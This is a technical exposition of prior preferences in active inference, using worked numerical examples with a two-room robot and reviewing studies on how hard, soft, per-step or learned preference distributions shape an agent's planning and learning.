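# Prior preferences as goals in active inference, and whether they compose in hierarchical models

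## What an active inference agent contains and where its goals sit

Active inference is a theory of perception, learning and decision-making that began in neuroscience and is now also used in robotics and machine learning. An active inference agent has a generative model, which is a probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world and the agent's own actions produce its observations. The agent uses this model to infer the state of the world from past observations and to choose actions that make its preferred observations likely. Its goal is a probability distribution over future observations or states that gives more probability to those the agent prefers. Researchers usually call this distribution the agent's "prior preferences" or "preference distribution" and write it as C.

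Most work on artificial agents instead states goals as rewards. In reinforcement learning, a reward function R(x, u) gives a number to each state x and action u. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) describe the standard problem in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*: the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of these numbers up to some horizon. This practice rests on Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reward hypothesis, that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. In *Active inference*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) object that good reward functions are hard to write. They ask, for example, whether an agent in charge of a thermostat should earn reward only for turning on the heating in winter. In their view, active inference avoids the problem by replacing the reward with prior beliefs about preferred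 outcomes. This seems to overstate the advantage, since somebody still has to specify those beliefs unless the agent learns them.

### The 2009 proposal

*Active Inference in String Diagrams* (Tull, Kleiner and St Clere Smithe, 2023) traces the replacement of rewards by priors to *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009). The 2009 paper specifies good behaviour by a probability distribution over desired states, and tests the idea on the mountain-car problem, a standard control exercise. A car must park at the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to climb directly, so it has to back up the opposite slope first to gain momentum.

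Friston and colleagues first adjusted the forces on the car until its long-run distribution over positions and velocities came close to the desired one, a bell curve around the parking place. The agent learned these dynamics over sixteen trials with its actions switched off. The researchers then removed the adjustments and switched action on. The agent's model still predicted that the car would be carried to the summit, and the agent acted to reduce the gap between predicted and sensed motion. The car backed away, climbed, and held its place, even against a simulated wind.

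The procedure uses no reward or value function. In the paper's phrase, "rewards are just sensory states that are visited frequently". The study was a proof of concept on one small problem, and the agent started with the correct form of the equations of motion. The researchers supplied the goal by optimising it into the training environment. This agent had a single set of expectations, which served as both its predictions and its goal, whereas researchers today mostly use models with a separate set for each.

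### The five components

The standard model is now a partially observable Markov decision process in discrete time over finite sets. The agent never sees the state of the world directly, and each state depends only on the previous state and action. The example used here, which is invented and uses round numbers, is a robot in a building with two rooms, one heated and one unheated. Its only sensor reads "warm" or "cold". A policy here means a sequence of actions, and the robot has two policies of one action each, to stay or to switch rooms.

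- A, the likelihood, gives the probability of each observation in each state. In the heated room the sensor reads warm with probability 0.9 and cold with 0.1. In the unheated room the figures are 0.3 and 0.7.
- B, the transitions, gives the probability of each next state for each present state and action. Staying leaves the robot where it is, and switching always takes it to the other room.
- D, the initial-state prior, gives each room 0.5.
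- E, the habit prior, gives the probability of each policy before any evidence or preference comes in: 0.75 for staying and 0.25 for switching. *Simulating Emotions*, which uses the same notation, offers frequently repeated behaviours as the typical case of a high value in E.
- C, the preference distribution, gives warm 0.8 and cold 0.2.

"Believes" and "wants" are shorthand for numbers in these tables. Whether they deserve the words is a separate matter.

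Authors group the letters slightly differently. *Active inference with reusable state-dependent value profiles* groups A, B and D as the agent's world model, and C and E as value parameters. Tull and colleagues place E inside the generative model and treat the policy as another hidden variable, so the agent must infer what it is about to do. Where E belongs is largely a matter of convention, but the placement of C has caused real problems, discussed below.

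### Inferring the present: variational free energy

Suppose the robot reads cold. Before the reading, its model gave cold a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.4. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the heated room is now 0.05 / 0.4 = 1/8, and the probability of the unheated room is 7/8.

With two states the sum is trivial. In a realistic model it runs over far too many combinations of states, so the agent works with a simpler distribution q(s) and adjusts it to minimise the variational free energy (VFE):

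F(q) = E_q[ln q(s) − ln P(o, s)] = KL[q(s) ‖ P(s)] − E_q[ln P(o|s)]

Here E_q is an average under q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. The first term on the right is complexity, or how far the agent's beliefs have moved from its prior. The second is accuracy, or how well the new beliefs predict the observation. If the robot ignores the reading and keeps q at 0.5 and 0.5, complexity is zero and F is 1.33. With the exact answer of 1/8 and 7/8, complexity rises to 0.32, but F falls to 0.92. This is the lowest possible value, because F is never less than the surprise of the observation, −ln P(o), which here is −ln 0.4, or 0.92.

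This calculation does not use C, so a robot that preferred cold would reach the same conclusion about which room it was in.

### Scoring the future: expected free energy

Preferences enter when the agent compares policies. For each policy π, the robot carries its present beliefs forward through B to get predicted states Q(s|π), and then through A to get predicted observations Q(o|π). The expected free energy (EFE) scores the result, and lower is better:

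G(π) = KL[Q(o|π) ‖ C(o)] + E_Q(s|π)[H[P(o|s)]]

The first term is risk, the divergence of predicted observations from preferred ones. The second is ambiguity. H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, so ambiguity is the noise that the agent expects in its observations. The same quantity splits another way:

G(π) = −E_Q(o|π)[ln C(o)] − E_Q(o|π)[KL[Q(s|o, π) ‖ Q(s|π)]]

The first average, without its minus sign, is the expected log preference, called pragmatic value. The second is epistemic value, the amount the agent expects to learn about the hidden state from its next observation. The robot's figures are as follows.

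| | Stay | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of warm | 0.375 | 0.825 |
| Risk | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Ambiguity | 0.575 | 0.361 |
| Pragmatic value | −1.090 | −0.466 |
| Epistemic value | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| G, by either route | 1.003 | 0.363 |

Up to rounding, risk plus ambiguity equals minus pragmatic value minus epistemic value in both columns. This is because risk is minus the entropy of the predicted observations, minus the pragmatic value, and epistemic value is that same entropy minus the ambiguity, so the entropy cancels on substitution. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the expected free energy*, give the general proof for models of this kind. They also warn that when risk is measured over states instead of observations, as some authors do, the sum is only an upper bound on the quantity above, provided that the preferences over states and over observations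 are consistent through A.

Switching is better on every row. It makes warmth more likely, and it probably takes the robot to the room where the sensor is more reliable. The risk of switching is almost zero because the predicted probability of warmth, 0.825, nearly matches the preferred 0.8. Risk would be slightly lower if warmth were slightly less likely, because risk is lowest when the prediction matches C, not when warmth is most likely.

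Recent papers often subtract a third term, novelty, which measures how much the agent expects to learn about the tables. Nuijten and colleagues include it for unknown model parameters in general. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) uses separate novelty terms for A and B. Both are zero for the robot because it already knows its tables.

### From scores to a plan

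The agent then combines habit, evidence and preference in one formula:

plan(π) = softmax(ln E(π) − F(π) − G(π))

The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results sum to one. Each policy's probability is therefore proportional to E(π) × e^(−F(π)) × e^(−G(π)). The F term lowers the probability of policies that fit the past observations badly. It matters when a policy is already under way, because the observations are then evidence of which policy the agent has been following. The robot has not yet acted, so F is 0.92 for both policies and cancels.

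That leaves a weight of 0.75 × 0.367 = 0.275 for staying and 0.25 × 0.696 = 0.174 for switching, or probabilities of 61% and 39%. The robot will probably stay in the cold, although switching has a much lower expected free energy, because its habit outweighs its preference. With equal habits, the probability of switching would be 65%. Torresan and colleagues use a version with no separate habit term, softmax(−G − F), which also gives 65%. Because habits (E) and preferences (C) can favour different actions, an agent's behaviour can be a misleading guide to its goals.

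The plan is a probability distribution over policies, so the agent still needs a way to choose an action. Tull and colleagues suggest that it can draw a policy at random from this distribution. In the experiments of Torresan and colleagues, the agent adds up the probabilities of all the policies that recommend each next action, then takes the action with the highest total.

### Two different "priors over observations"

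Two of the robot's distributions could be called a prior over observations. The first is the marginal likelihood, P(o|m), where m is the model. It comes from averaging A over D, and before the first reading it assigned 0.6 to warm and 0.4 to cold. The second, P(o;C), represents the robot's preferences and assigns 0.8 to warm and 0.2 to cold.

The literature has often used P(o) for both the probability of an outcome under the generative model and the agent's preferences. Sajid and colleagues, for example, use it in both senses on nearby pages. Champion and colleagues argue that the problem goes beyond notation, because a generative model has only one marginal distribution over observations, P(o|m). They therefore treat P(o;C) as a separate target distribution that is not part of the generative model. They quote a 2019 paper in which Thomas Parr and Karl Friston write that the preference "is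 the same as the evidence" (the marginal likelihood) for a model.

They also work out what follows from conflating the two. Suppose a joint distribution built on the preferences has the same likelihood, P(o|s), and the same posterior, P(s|o), as the generative model. Writing Bayes' theorem for each and cancelling the likelihood then shows that P(s) is proportional to P(s;C). Both sum to one, so they must be equal, which means the agent's beliefs about its state must match its preferences over states.

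In the robot example, preferences of 5/6 for the heated room and 1/6 for the unheated one would produce C through A. If the robot adopted these as its prior D, it would give the heated room a probability of 42% after a cold reading, instead of 12.5%. Its preference for the heated room would distort its belief about where it is. Champion and colleagues find the double assumption only in older presentations, and note that the standard textbook, by Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston (2022), does not make it.

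There is a case for the older usage, which treats preferences as predictions. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) write in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* that an agent's model may have an optimism bias, which scores preferred sensations as more likely. For them, a preference is something the agent believes it is likely to work towards. They base this on physics, arguing that a system that persists returns to a steady-state distribution after a disturbance, and that this distribution is its preferences. Champion and colleagues grant that predicted and preferred observations might coincide for a system in such a steady state. But an agent is not always in one, as with a robot standing in a cold room. Separating the two seems right, at least for planning, so from here on P(o|m) refers to predicted observations and P(o;C) to preferred ones.

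Preferences kept separate from a predictive model can still be multiplied into it later. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) starts from a purely predictive model p and multiplies it by preference priors over states and observations. The resulting augmented model is marked with a hat to distinguish it from the forecast. This notation alone does not prevent optimistic inference, a known error in which an agent that simply conditions on reaching its goal comes to favour plans that would need good luck. To prevent that, the paper adds to the free energy an entropy term that Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues proposed in 2024.

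### Channels, effects and string diagrams

To ask whether goals fit together when models are joined, we need a notation for joining them. Tull and colleagues use string diagrams, which come from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how processes compose. The finite version requires only matrices. A wire stands for a finite set of values, such as the two rooms. A box stands for a table of non-negative numbers, with one entry for each pair of input and output values. The diagrams are read from bottom to top.

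Connecting one box to the next multiplies their matrices, which sums over the values on the wire between them. Two boxes side by side act independently, and their joint table contains every product of an entry from one with an entry from the other. A wire can split, which copies its value for use in two places, or end in a discard symbol, which sums that variable out.

Three kinds of box matter most here:

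- A channel is a box that gives each input a probability distribution over outputs. With inputs as columns, every column of its matrix sums to one. The robot's A is a channel, and so is B.
- A distribution is a box with no input, or a single column that sums to one. D and E are distributions.
- An effect is a box with no output, or a single row of non-negative numbers. It gives each value a score, and the scores need not sum to one.

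Placing an effect on top of a distribution gives a single number, the average score, and the diagrams use this to combine preferences with predictions. Tull and colleagues define C as a distribution over future observations, then turn it upside down so that it acts as an effect. For the robot, placing the row (0.8, 0.2) on top of the predicted observations gives 0.8 × 0.825 + 0.2 × 0.175 = 0.695 for switching, and 0.425 for staying. Bayesian updating also places the observation on its wire as an effect, then rescales what is left so that it sums to one.

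In the robot's diagram, D sits at the bottom and outputs a wire for the first room, which splits in two. One copy goes up through A to the first sensor reading. The other enters B together with the policy wire from E. B outputs the second room, which goes up through another copy of A to the second reading. This is the whole generative model. It doesn't include C, which is added only at planning time, as a cap on the wire for the future reading.

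A diagram with an unconnected wire at the bottom represents an open generative model, which takes an input, and such models can stack to form a hierarchy. Tull and colleagues draw the high levels of a hierarchy at the bottom because their diagrams run upwards from causes to results. An overall plan of action therefore appears below the fine motor movements, and the predictions that the neuroscience literature calls "top-down" travel up the page.

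## Writing a goal as a preference distribution

The robot's goal consists of two numbers, 0.8 for warm and 0.2 for cold. To choose them, a designer has to decide whether the goal concerns the sensor reading or the room, how strongly the agent should prefer one outcome to another, and whether the preference should stay the same at every step. Torresan and colleagues observe that active inference researchers have hardly studied how such decisions affect an agent. The effects can be large, and some combinations of preferences are mathematically impossible.

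### Observations or hidden states

Preferences over observations are usually the easiest to write, because the designer only has to specify what the sensors should read. The Python library pymdp, which implements active inference in discrete models, stores these preferences in C as a relative log probability for each outcome. Entries of 1.39 for warm and 0 for cold give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 after normalisation, because e^1.39 is about 4. Adding the same constant to both entries doesn't change these probabilities.

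*The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia et al., 2022), a survey for deep learning researchers, points out that preferences of this kind need only a snapshot of the environment in the right condition. It also reports that artificial agents have rarely used them, because a preferred observation is hard to match when it has many dimensions, as a camera image does. The alternative, a preference over hidden states, requires the agent either to have its model and preferred states in advance or to infer the preferred states from preferred observations, as some robotics projects have done.

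Hidden states are often closer than observations to what the designer cares about. A robot that prefers the room to be heated has a reason to avoid a faulty sensor that always reads "warm", provided its model represents the fault, while a robot that prefers the reading "warm" does not. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) reserves the phrase "intended behavior" for agents that pursue preferred states instead of preferred observations. But when a model learns its own hidden states with neural networks, the designer may be unable to tell which internal state corresponds to the goal. Champion and colleagues give this as a reason to define preferences over observations instead. Da Costa and colleagues also recommend preferences over observations when the agent does not yet know its generative model or is still adding states to it.

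Most agents have several sensors, and the designer may care about only some of them. In *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (Champion, Grześ and Bowman, 2022), the designer can leave a variable out of C. The framework then sets the risk for that variable to zero, as if the agent preferred whatever it predicts. Only ambiguity remains, so the agent merely avoids noisy readings. A flat preference instead gives every policy the same pragmatic value, so only epistemic value distinguishes them, and the agent seeks readings it can learn from.

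The same framework allows a joint preference over several variables. One of its test tasks requires a joint preference because the right position for an object depends on the object's shape. Separate preferences for shape and position could not express that dependence.

### Hard or soft

A hard goal puts nearly all the probability on one outcome, and a soft goal spreads it over two or more. With continuous observations, the designer can set the hardness with a single number. *JAXbounce* (2026), a benchmark based on a game like Pong, places a bell curve centred on 1 over the observation channel that signals a collision with the ball. The curve's variance controls how strongly the agent prefers that value.

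If C gives an outcome zero probability, any policy that might produce that outcome has infinite risk. A robot with a preference of exactly 1 for warm could not compare its two policies, because even the heated room gives a cold reading one time in ten. A preference of 0.99 avoids this problem. It raises the expected free energy of staying from 1.00 to 2.80 and that of switching from 0.36 to 0.71. With the original habits, the probability of switching rises from 39% to 73%, so the harder goal outweighs the robot's habit of staying. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) shows that a very soft goal can leave the agent distracted by information-seeking.

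### One final goal or a goal for each step

The expected free energy of a policy is a sum over future steps, and C can differ at each step. A designer who knows a good route can give the agent a series of intermediate goals by writing a different preference for every step. Torresan and colleagues call this goal shaping and tested it together with the choice between hard and soft goals.

The agents start in the top left corner of a 3 × 3 grid without obstacles and have to reach the bottom right corner. They observe their position directly, so the table A is known and only the transitions B have to be learned. Each action has a deterministic outcome, but the agents have no record of the actions they have taken and must infer them. An episode has five steps, which allows four moves. With four possible actions per move, there are 256 policies, and the six that reach the goal each consist of two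 moves down and two moves right.

All the preferences in the experiment are over positions. Hard preferences put nearly all the probability on one tile, and soft preferences give each tile a probability based on how many moves it is from the preferred tile. The researchers trained ten agents of each of the four kinds for 200 episodes.

| | Hard goal | Soft goal |
|---|---|---|
| A goal for each step | All agents reached the goal in every episode from the 8th onwards | Slower learning; success fell below 100% in several episodes even after the 17th |
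| One final goal | Sharp drop in success around episode 50, then recovery; on the goal tile 14.2% of the time | Larger drop around episode 50, then recovery; on the goal tile 15% of the time |

After the drop, at least 60% of the agents with one final goal succeeded in most episodes. An agent can reach the goal no earlier than the fifth step, so it can spend at most 20% of its time there. The figures of 14.2% and 15% therefore correspond to success in about 71% and 75% of episodes. With ten agents of each kind, this difference is too small to show that soft goals are better when there is no goal shaping.

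Unsurprisingly, intermediate goals helped, since they revealed the route. The other agents at times considered some failing policies more probable than successful ones, mostly because the failing policies had lower risk. Torresan and colleagues trace this mistake to how the Kullback–Leibler divergence treats uncertainty. An agent that has rarely tried a policy has only a vague prediction of where it leads, and a vague prediction is closer to a sharply peaked preference than a confident prediction of some other tile is.

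An invented calculation on the same grid gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose a hard goal gives 0.92 to the preferred tile and 0.01 to each of the other eight. A soft goal divides the probability by e for every move between a tile and the preferred one. The agent knows one successful route perfectly, two moves right and then two moves down, and where the goals change from step to step they follow this route. There is also a route that it has never tried, for which it gives every tile a probability of 1/9 at each step. The total risk over four moves is then:

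| | Known successful route | Untried route |
|---|---|---|
| One final goal, hard | 13.9 | 7.6 |
| One final goal, soft | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| A goal for each step, hard | 0.3 | 7.6 |
| A goal for each step, soft | 3.5 | 2.1 |

Only the hard goals for each step make the known route look better. With one final goal, the known route does badly because the agent is certain to spend three steps on tiles that are not the goal. With soft goals for each step, the agent follows the intended route exactly but is still penalised, because a certain position can never match a spread-out preference. Torresan and colleagues make the same point about their own soft-goal agents, whose policies all ended up with similar risk. In their experiment too, variational free energy and expected free energy consistently favoured the same policy only for agents with hard goals for each step.

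They suggest that softening a single final goal can limit the error. This doesn't happen in the calculation above, where the untried route leads by 6.3 with the hard goal and by 6.8 with the soft one. Whether softening helps probably depends on the shape of the preference and how much the agent already knows about the alternatives.

Two features of the agents kept them from failing more often. First, vague predictions raise a policy's variational free energy, which partly offsets the policy's low risk. Second, the agents chose each action by its total probability across policies rather than by following the most probable policy. The successful policies together usually gave moving right or down enough probability to be chosen. With a different rule for choosing actions, the same preferences could have produced much worse results.

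The error also had the benefit of encouraging exploration. An agent that follows an unfamiliar policy finds out where it leads, so the risk term adds to the effect of the novelty terms, which are there to encourage exploration. Agents with a single final goal eventually found all six successful routes and learned more about the grid's transitions, while agents with hard goals for each step settled on one route and learned little about the rest. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the more exploratory agents might cope better with a blocked path, which seems plausible, but the experiment did not test this.

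These percentages come from one small, fully observable grid with hand-written preferences, so they will not carry over to other tasks. But the finding that preferences affect learning has some support elsewhere. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) simulates agents that must manage bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, and compares ways to make them prioritise one need, including reweighting C. C is not in the rule these agents use to learn their likelihood, but reweighting it still changed what they learned, because an agent committed to relieving one need visits a narrower range of bodily states. On the original test layouts, reweighting improved survival where the unmodified agent was struggling and reduced it where that agent was already coping.

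### Learning preferences from experts

A designer often does not know a good route, or cannot describe one in terms of the agent's observations. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, learn the preferences from expert demonstrations instead. Their main example is the mountain-car problem, where a fixed preference for the summit (which they call a global preference) gives the agent no reason to back away from the summit first. The agent needs a local preference, which specifies what should happen next from where it is now.

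Their method has two stages. First, a neural network learns to predict an expert's next observation from the current one, using 5,000 pairs of successive observations. The learned distribution p(o_{t+1}|o_t) then replaces C. At each step, the agent receives a reward equal to the log of this preference plus an epistemic term, and it learns a policy from these rewards with deep Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Like goal shaping, this gives the agent intermediate goals, but they depend on its current observation rather than the time step. An agent that falls behind the expert's schedule should therefore still get useful guidance.

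Shin and colleagues tested the method on three standard control tasks and averaged the results over 50 runs:

- In mountain car, agents with a global preference learned very little, while those with learned preferences succeeded.
- In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the global preference also worked but the agents learned more slowly.
- In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link arm, the researchers found the global preference too ambiguous to define and did not test one.

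The epistemic term made no significant difference in any of the tasks, and in CartPole the agents learned faster at first without it. The researchers suspect that the term is unstable before the agent has learned its model. The paper's table and discussion number the experimental settings differently, so these comparisons rely on the discussion to identify each curve.

Shin and colleagues also compared their method with two established ways of learning from demonstrations. On both mountain car and CartPole, their method did better than maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from expert behaviour. Behavioural cloning, which imitates the expert's actions, did about as well as their method on mountain car and better on CartPole. Both tasks are simple, and Shin and colleagues describe the learning process as unstable.

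A more general problem with preferences learned this way is that a record of what an expert does next contains the expert's route as well as the destination. The agent cannot tell a detour the task required from one the expert made out of habit, so it will come to prefer both. C then includes some of what belongs in the habit prior E.

### Using a reward as an observation

Many test environments already come with a reward function, and researchers often reuse it. One way is to treat the reward as part of what the agent observes. Each observation then has two parts, the ordinary sensor reading and the reward, and the agent has to model both. C favours high values of the reward. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020), such an agent learns where the rewards are by counting how often each state has come with each reward. These counts gradually fill in the part of A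 that links states to rewards.

This saves the designer from writing C by hand, but someone still has to design the reward. Mazzaglia and colleagues note that reward functions are not naturally available and that this approach works well only in well-engineered environments. Torresan and colleagues go further and say that specifying a preference distribution is effectively the same task as designing a reward function. They compare a hard goal to a sparse reward, which an agent gets only on success, and a soft goal to a dense reward.

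A designer can also convert a reward into a preference over states. Çatal and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian policy selection using active inference*, did this for mountain car, where the only reward is +1 at the top. Their preference was a bell curve centred on the states in which the car is at the top after time step 100. Among randomly imagined trajectories, those that reached the top then had the lowest expected free energy. The step number matters because it leaves the car time to back away before climbing. The reward function does not contain this information, so the researchers had to supply it. They say that finding the preferred states that match a reward is, in general, equivalent to learning a value function, a central task of reinforcement learning.

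A designer can also supply no goal. Sajid and colleagues started an agent with a flat preference over outcomes and let it update C by counting the outcomes it encountered, so that frequent outcomes became preferred. In their test environment, a frozen lake with a hole in the ice and a Frisbee to fetch, this could produce an agent that sought the Frisbee or one that sought the hole. The method may be an interesting model of how animals form preferences, but it is of little use to a designer who wants the agent to fetch the Frisbee.

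### Why some preferences over observations are impossible

Suppose a designer wants to state preferences over both the room and the reading, or wants to write one and derive the other. The two sets of preferences then have to belong to a single joint distribution, the target distribution T(o, s). Champion and colleagues examine the usual assumption about this target, which is that it shares the likelihood of the generative model. In other words, the agent may prefer some states to others, but within each state it accepts the readings that the state normally produces:

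T(o, s) = P(o|s) T(s)

Let C_s stand for the preferences over states and C_o for those over observations. Summing over the states gives

C_o = A C_s

Any preferences over states therefore determine the preferences over observations. The reverse does not hold. Take a sensor with two possible readings and two hidden states. The first state produces the two readings with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the second with 0.2 and 0.8, so these pairs are the columns of A. If the agent prefers the first state with probability p, its preference for the first reading must be

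0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

Since p lies between 0 and 1, the preferred probability of the first reading must lie between 0.2 and 0.9. A preference of 0.8 is possible, with p = 0.86. A preference of 0.95 would require p = 0.75 / 0.7 = 1.07 and a probability of −0.07 for the second state, so no distribution over states can produce it. Rescaling these numbers does not help, because A is invertible, so they are the only solution. Champion and colleagues give an example with a noisier sensor, whose columns are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). Preferring its two readings with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 would require values of 2 and −1 for the state probabilities.

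In general, C_o must be a weighted average of the columns of A. When each state produces its own reading with certainty, these averages cover every possible distribution, so the designer can choose any C_o. The range of permitted choices shrinks as the sensor gets noisier. It is also small when there are many more possible observations than states, as with camera images.

With the robot's own sensor, the preference for warm must lie between 0.3 and 0.9, so the original 0.8 is allowed but the harder goal of 0.99 is not. More generally, a noisy sensor rules out hard goals over observations. A hard goal over states is always allowed, but the preference over observations that follows from it is only as sharp as the sensor.

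An impossible preference does not stop an agent from planning. The robot with a preference of 0.99 could still compute its risk and choose a policy, because risk over observations compares two distributions over readings and does not involve preferred states. In the two-state example, the lowest possible risk with a preference of 0.95 is 0.02 rather than zero, but risk still falls steadily as the first state becomes more likely. With the permitted preference of 0.8, risk is lowest when the agent is only 86% likely to be in the first state. If the designer just wants the agent to be in that state, the impossible preference expresses this better. Champion and colleagues say that the conflict lies in the mathematical derivations, and that working implementations exist with preferences over either states or observations. The conflict becomes a problem when one agent needs both, or when someone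 translates a result from one kind of agent to the other.

If an agent starts with a flat likelihood, as Sajid and colleagues' agent did, the columns of A are identical, and the only permitted preference over observations is the flat one. More preferences become permitted as the agent learns what its observations mean. Champion and colleagues leave open whether preferences that an agent learns by counting outcomes are compatible with its likelihood.

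### Which forms of the expected free energy survive

The expected free energy appears in the literature in four forms, and the choice of preferences determines which of them an agent can use. The first two are familiar from the robot:

- risk over observations plus ambiguity
- minus information gain (the epistemic value) minus pragmatic value
- risk over states plus ambiguity, where risk is KL[Q(s|π) ‖ C_s]
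- expected energy minus entropy, where the energy is −ln T(o, s) averaged over the agent's predictions, and the entropy is that of the predicted states

The last form rewards a policy for keeping many states within reach, as well as for leading to preferred ones. Champion and colleagues show that when the target shares the model's likelihood, the last two forms are equal to each other, as the first two are, and never smaller than the first two. They then ask which form should serve as the definition from which the others follow. The answer depends on the designer's choice:

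| | Impossible preferences over observations | Permitted preferences over observations | Preferences over states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk over observations + ambiguity | Definition | Definition | Lower bound only |
| Information gain and pragmatic value | Equal to it | Equal to it | Lower bound only |
| Risk over states + ambiguity | Undefined | Upper bound | Definition |
| Expected energy and entropy | Undefined | Upper bound | Equal to it |

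The first column follows because the equality of the first two forms does not depend on C_s. The last two forms need a distribution over preferred states, and there is none in this case.

Champion and colleagues count an upper bound as a successful recovery because minimising it also pushes down the quantity below it, whereas minimising a lower bound may not push down the quantity above it. By this standard, a definition based on observations recovers all four forms, while one based on states recovers only two. However, the definition based on states has a derivation. In their 2022 textbook, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston derive it from the assumption that the agent's states will match its preferred states at some future time. According to Champion and colleagues, nobody has yet rigorously derived the definition based on observations for models with noisy sensors, and researchers accept it because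 it is intuitive.

The distance between the two definitions is the expected divergence between two posteriors, the agent's predicted beliefs about the state after an observation and the beliefs it would have if its preferences were its prior. Da Costa and colleagues give the same identity and treat this divergence as approximately zero when they replace risk over states with risk over outcomes. For the robot it is not close to zero. Its preferences of 5/6 and 1/6 over the rooms match those of 0.8 and 0.2 over readings, so both definitions apply to the same goal:

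| | Stay | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over observations | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Risk over states | 1.214 | 0.007 |
| Probability of the policy, using observations | 61% | 39% |
| Probability of the policy, using states | 42% | 58% |

The robot will probably stay in the cold if risk is defined over observations and probably leave if it is defined over states, although its model, habits and preferences are the same. The unheated room sometimes gives a warm reading, which lowers risk over observations but not risk over states. Champion and colleagues ask whether the choice of definition affects behaviour but leave the question for later work. This small example suggests that it can, at least when the sensor is noisy and habits are strong, so an upper bound is not always a safe substitute for the quantity it bounds.

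When the states have a clear meaning, the safest course for a designer is to write preferences over states and compute the preferences over observations from them, which always gives a consistent pair. If the states have no clear meaning, or the agent has yet to learn them, preferences over observations are the practical choice, and the designer can make them as hard as necessary as long as the agent uses only the first two forms. Before combining the two kinds of preferences, the designer should check that C_o is a weighted average of the columns of A. The same check applies between the levels of a hierarchical model, where the states of one level take the place of the observations of another.

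## Computing a plan from preferences: exact updates and expected free energy

Once the designer has written C, the agent has to turn it into a probability for each policy. The robot used the formula softmax(ln E − F − G), but this report has not yet explained why the formula combines these three terms or why G is the right way to score the future. Tull and colleagues derive the formula from the structure of the agent's model and argue that earlier justifications were unclear.

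An agent can plan using the same operation it uses for perception. Just as it updates its prior over hidden states when it receives an observation, it updates its habits E by assuming that its preferences will come true. The resulting plan gives the probability that the agent is following each policy, given its past observations and the assumption that the future will match its preferences.

*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) describes this as a reversal of the usual problem of finding actions that would reach a goal. The agent assumes that it has reached the goal and infers which actions it most probably took.

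### The exact plan

For a definite observation o, the exact plan is

plan(π) ∝ E(π) × P(o|π) × Σ_o′ C(o′) P(o′|π, o)

Here o′ runs over the possible future observations, and ∝ means the agent divides by the total so that the plan sums to one. The formula is Proposition 29 of Tull and colleagues. Its three factors are the policy's habit, the probability of the present observation under the policy, and the policy's average preference, which is C averaged over the predicted observations.

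The derivation splits the model into two parts at the present. The first goes from the policy to the present states and observations, and the second goes from the policy and the present states to the future. The observation bears directly only on the first part, so the agent can update that part separately, which gives the factor P(o|π) and a revised belief about the present state. The agent then uses the revised belief to predict the future and adds C to that prediction as an effect.

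For the robot that has just read cold, P(o|π) is 0.4 under both policies, so it cancels. The average preference is 0.425 for staying and 0.695 for switching. With habits of 0.75 and 0.25, the exact plan gives 65% to staying and 35% to switching, which in this case is close to the free-energy formula's 61% and 39%.

Exact updating can be tractable for small models, although Tull and colleagues call it intractable. If each state depends only on the previous one, and C is a product of separate preferences for each step, the agent can do the sum one step at a time, and the computation for each policy grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Exact updating does become intractable when a single step has a very large number of possible states, as in most realistic models.

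### Updating on a soft preference

If the agent prefers one outcome and gives every other outcome zero, "assuming that its preferences will come true" has a clear meaning. The agent conditions on that outcome by Bayes' rule. A soft preference is a distribution over outcomes, and there are several reasonable ways to update on a distribution. Tull and colleagues discuss three, two of which they take from work by the computer scientist Bart Jacobs:

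- Pearl's rule multiplies each policy's habit by its average preference and then normalises: E(π) Σ_o C(o) P(o|π). The exact plan above uses this rule.
- Jeffrey's rule works out how probable each policy would be if a given outcome occurred, does this for every outcome, and averages the results with C as the weights: Σ_o C(o) P(π|o).
- The VFE update averages the logarithms of those same probabilities, then exponentiates and normalises: exp(Σ_o C(o) ln P(π|o)). This is the distribution that minimises variational free energy when the evidence is soft.

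Tull and colleagues introduce the variational free energy (VFE) update themselves. They point out that an agent performs Bayesian updating by minimising VFE only when its observations are definite, although researchers often make the claim without this restriction.

The three rules can give different plans. Suppose the robot has a perfect sensor, equal habits and two new policies. The "90% policy" leads to a warm reading with probability 0.9, and the "50% policy" does so with probability 0.5. The table shows the probability each rule gives the 90% policy under soft and hard preferences for warmth. The last row uses the expected free energy, softmax(−G). Ambiguity is zero because the sensor is perfect, so G is just the risk.

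| Probability of the 90% policy | C = (0.7, 0.3) | C = (0.99, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl's rule | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Jeffrey's rule | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| VFE update | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Expected free energy | 0.49 | 0.81 |

With the soft preference, Pearl's rule favours the 90% policy, because warm has the higher value in C and this policy produces it more often. Jeffrey's rule leaves the habits unchanged, because with equal habits the robot already expects a warm reading with probability 0.7, as C specifies. The VFE update slightly favours the 50% policy, because a cold reading would reduce the probability of the 90% policy to 1/6, and averaging logarithms penalises small probabilities heavily.

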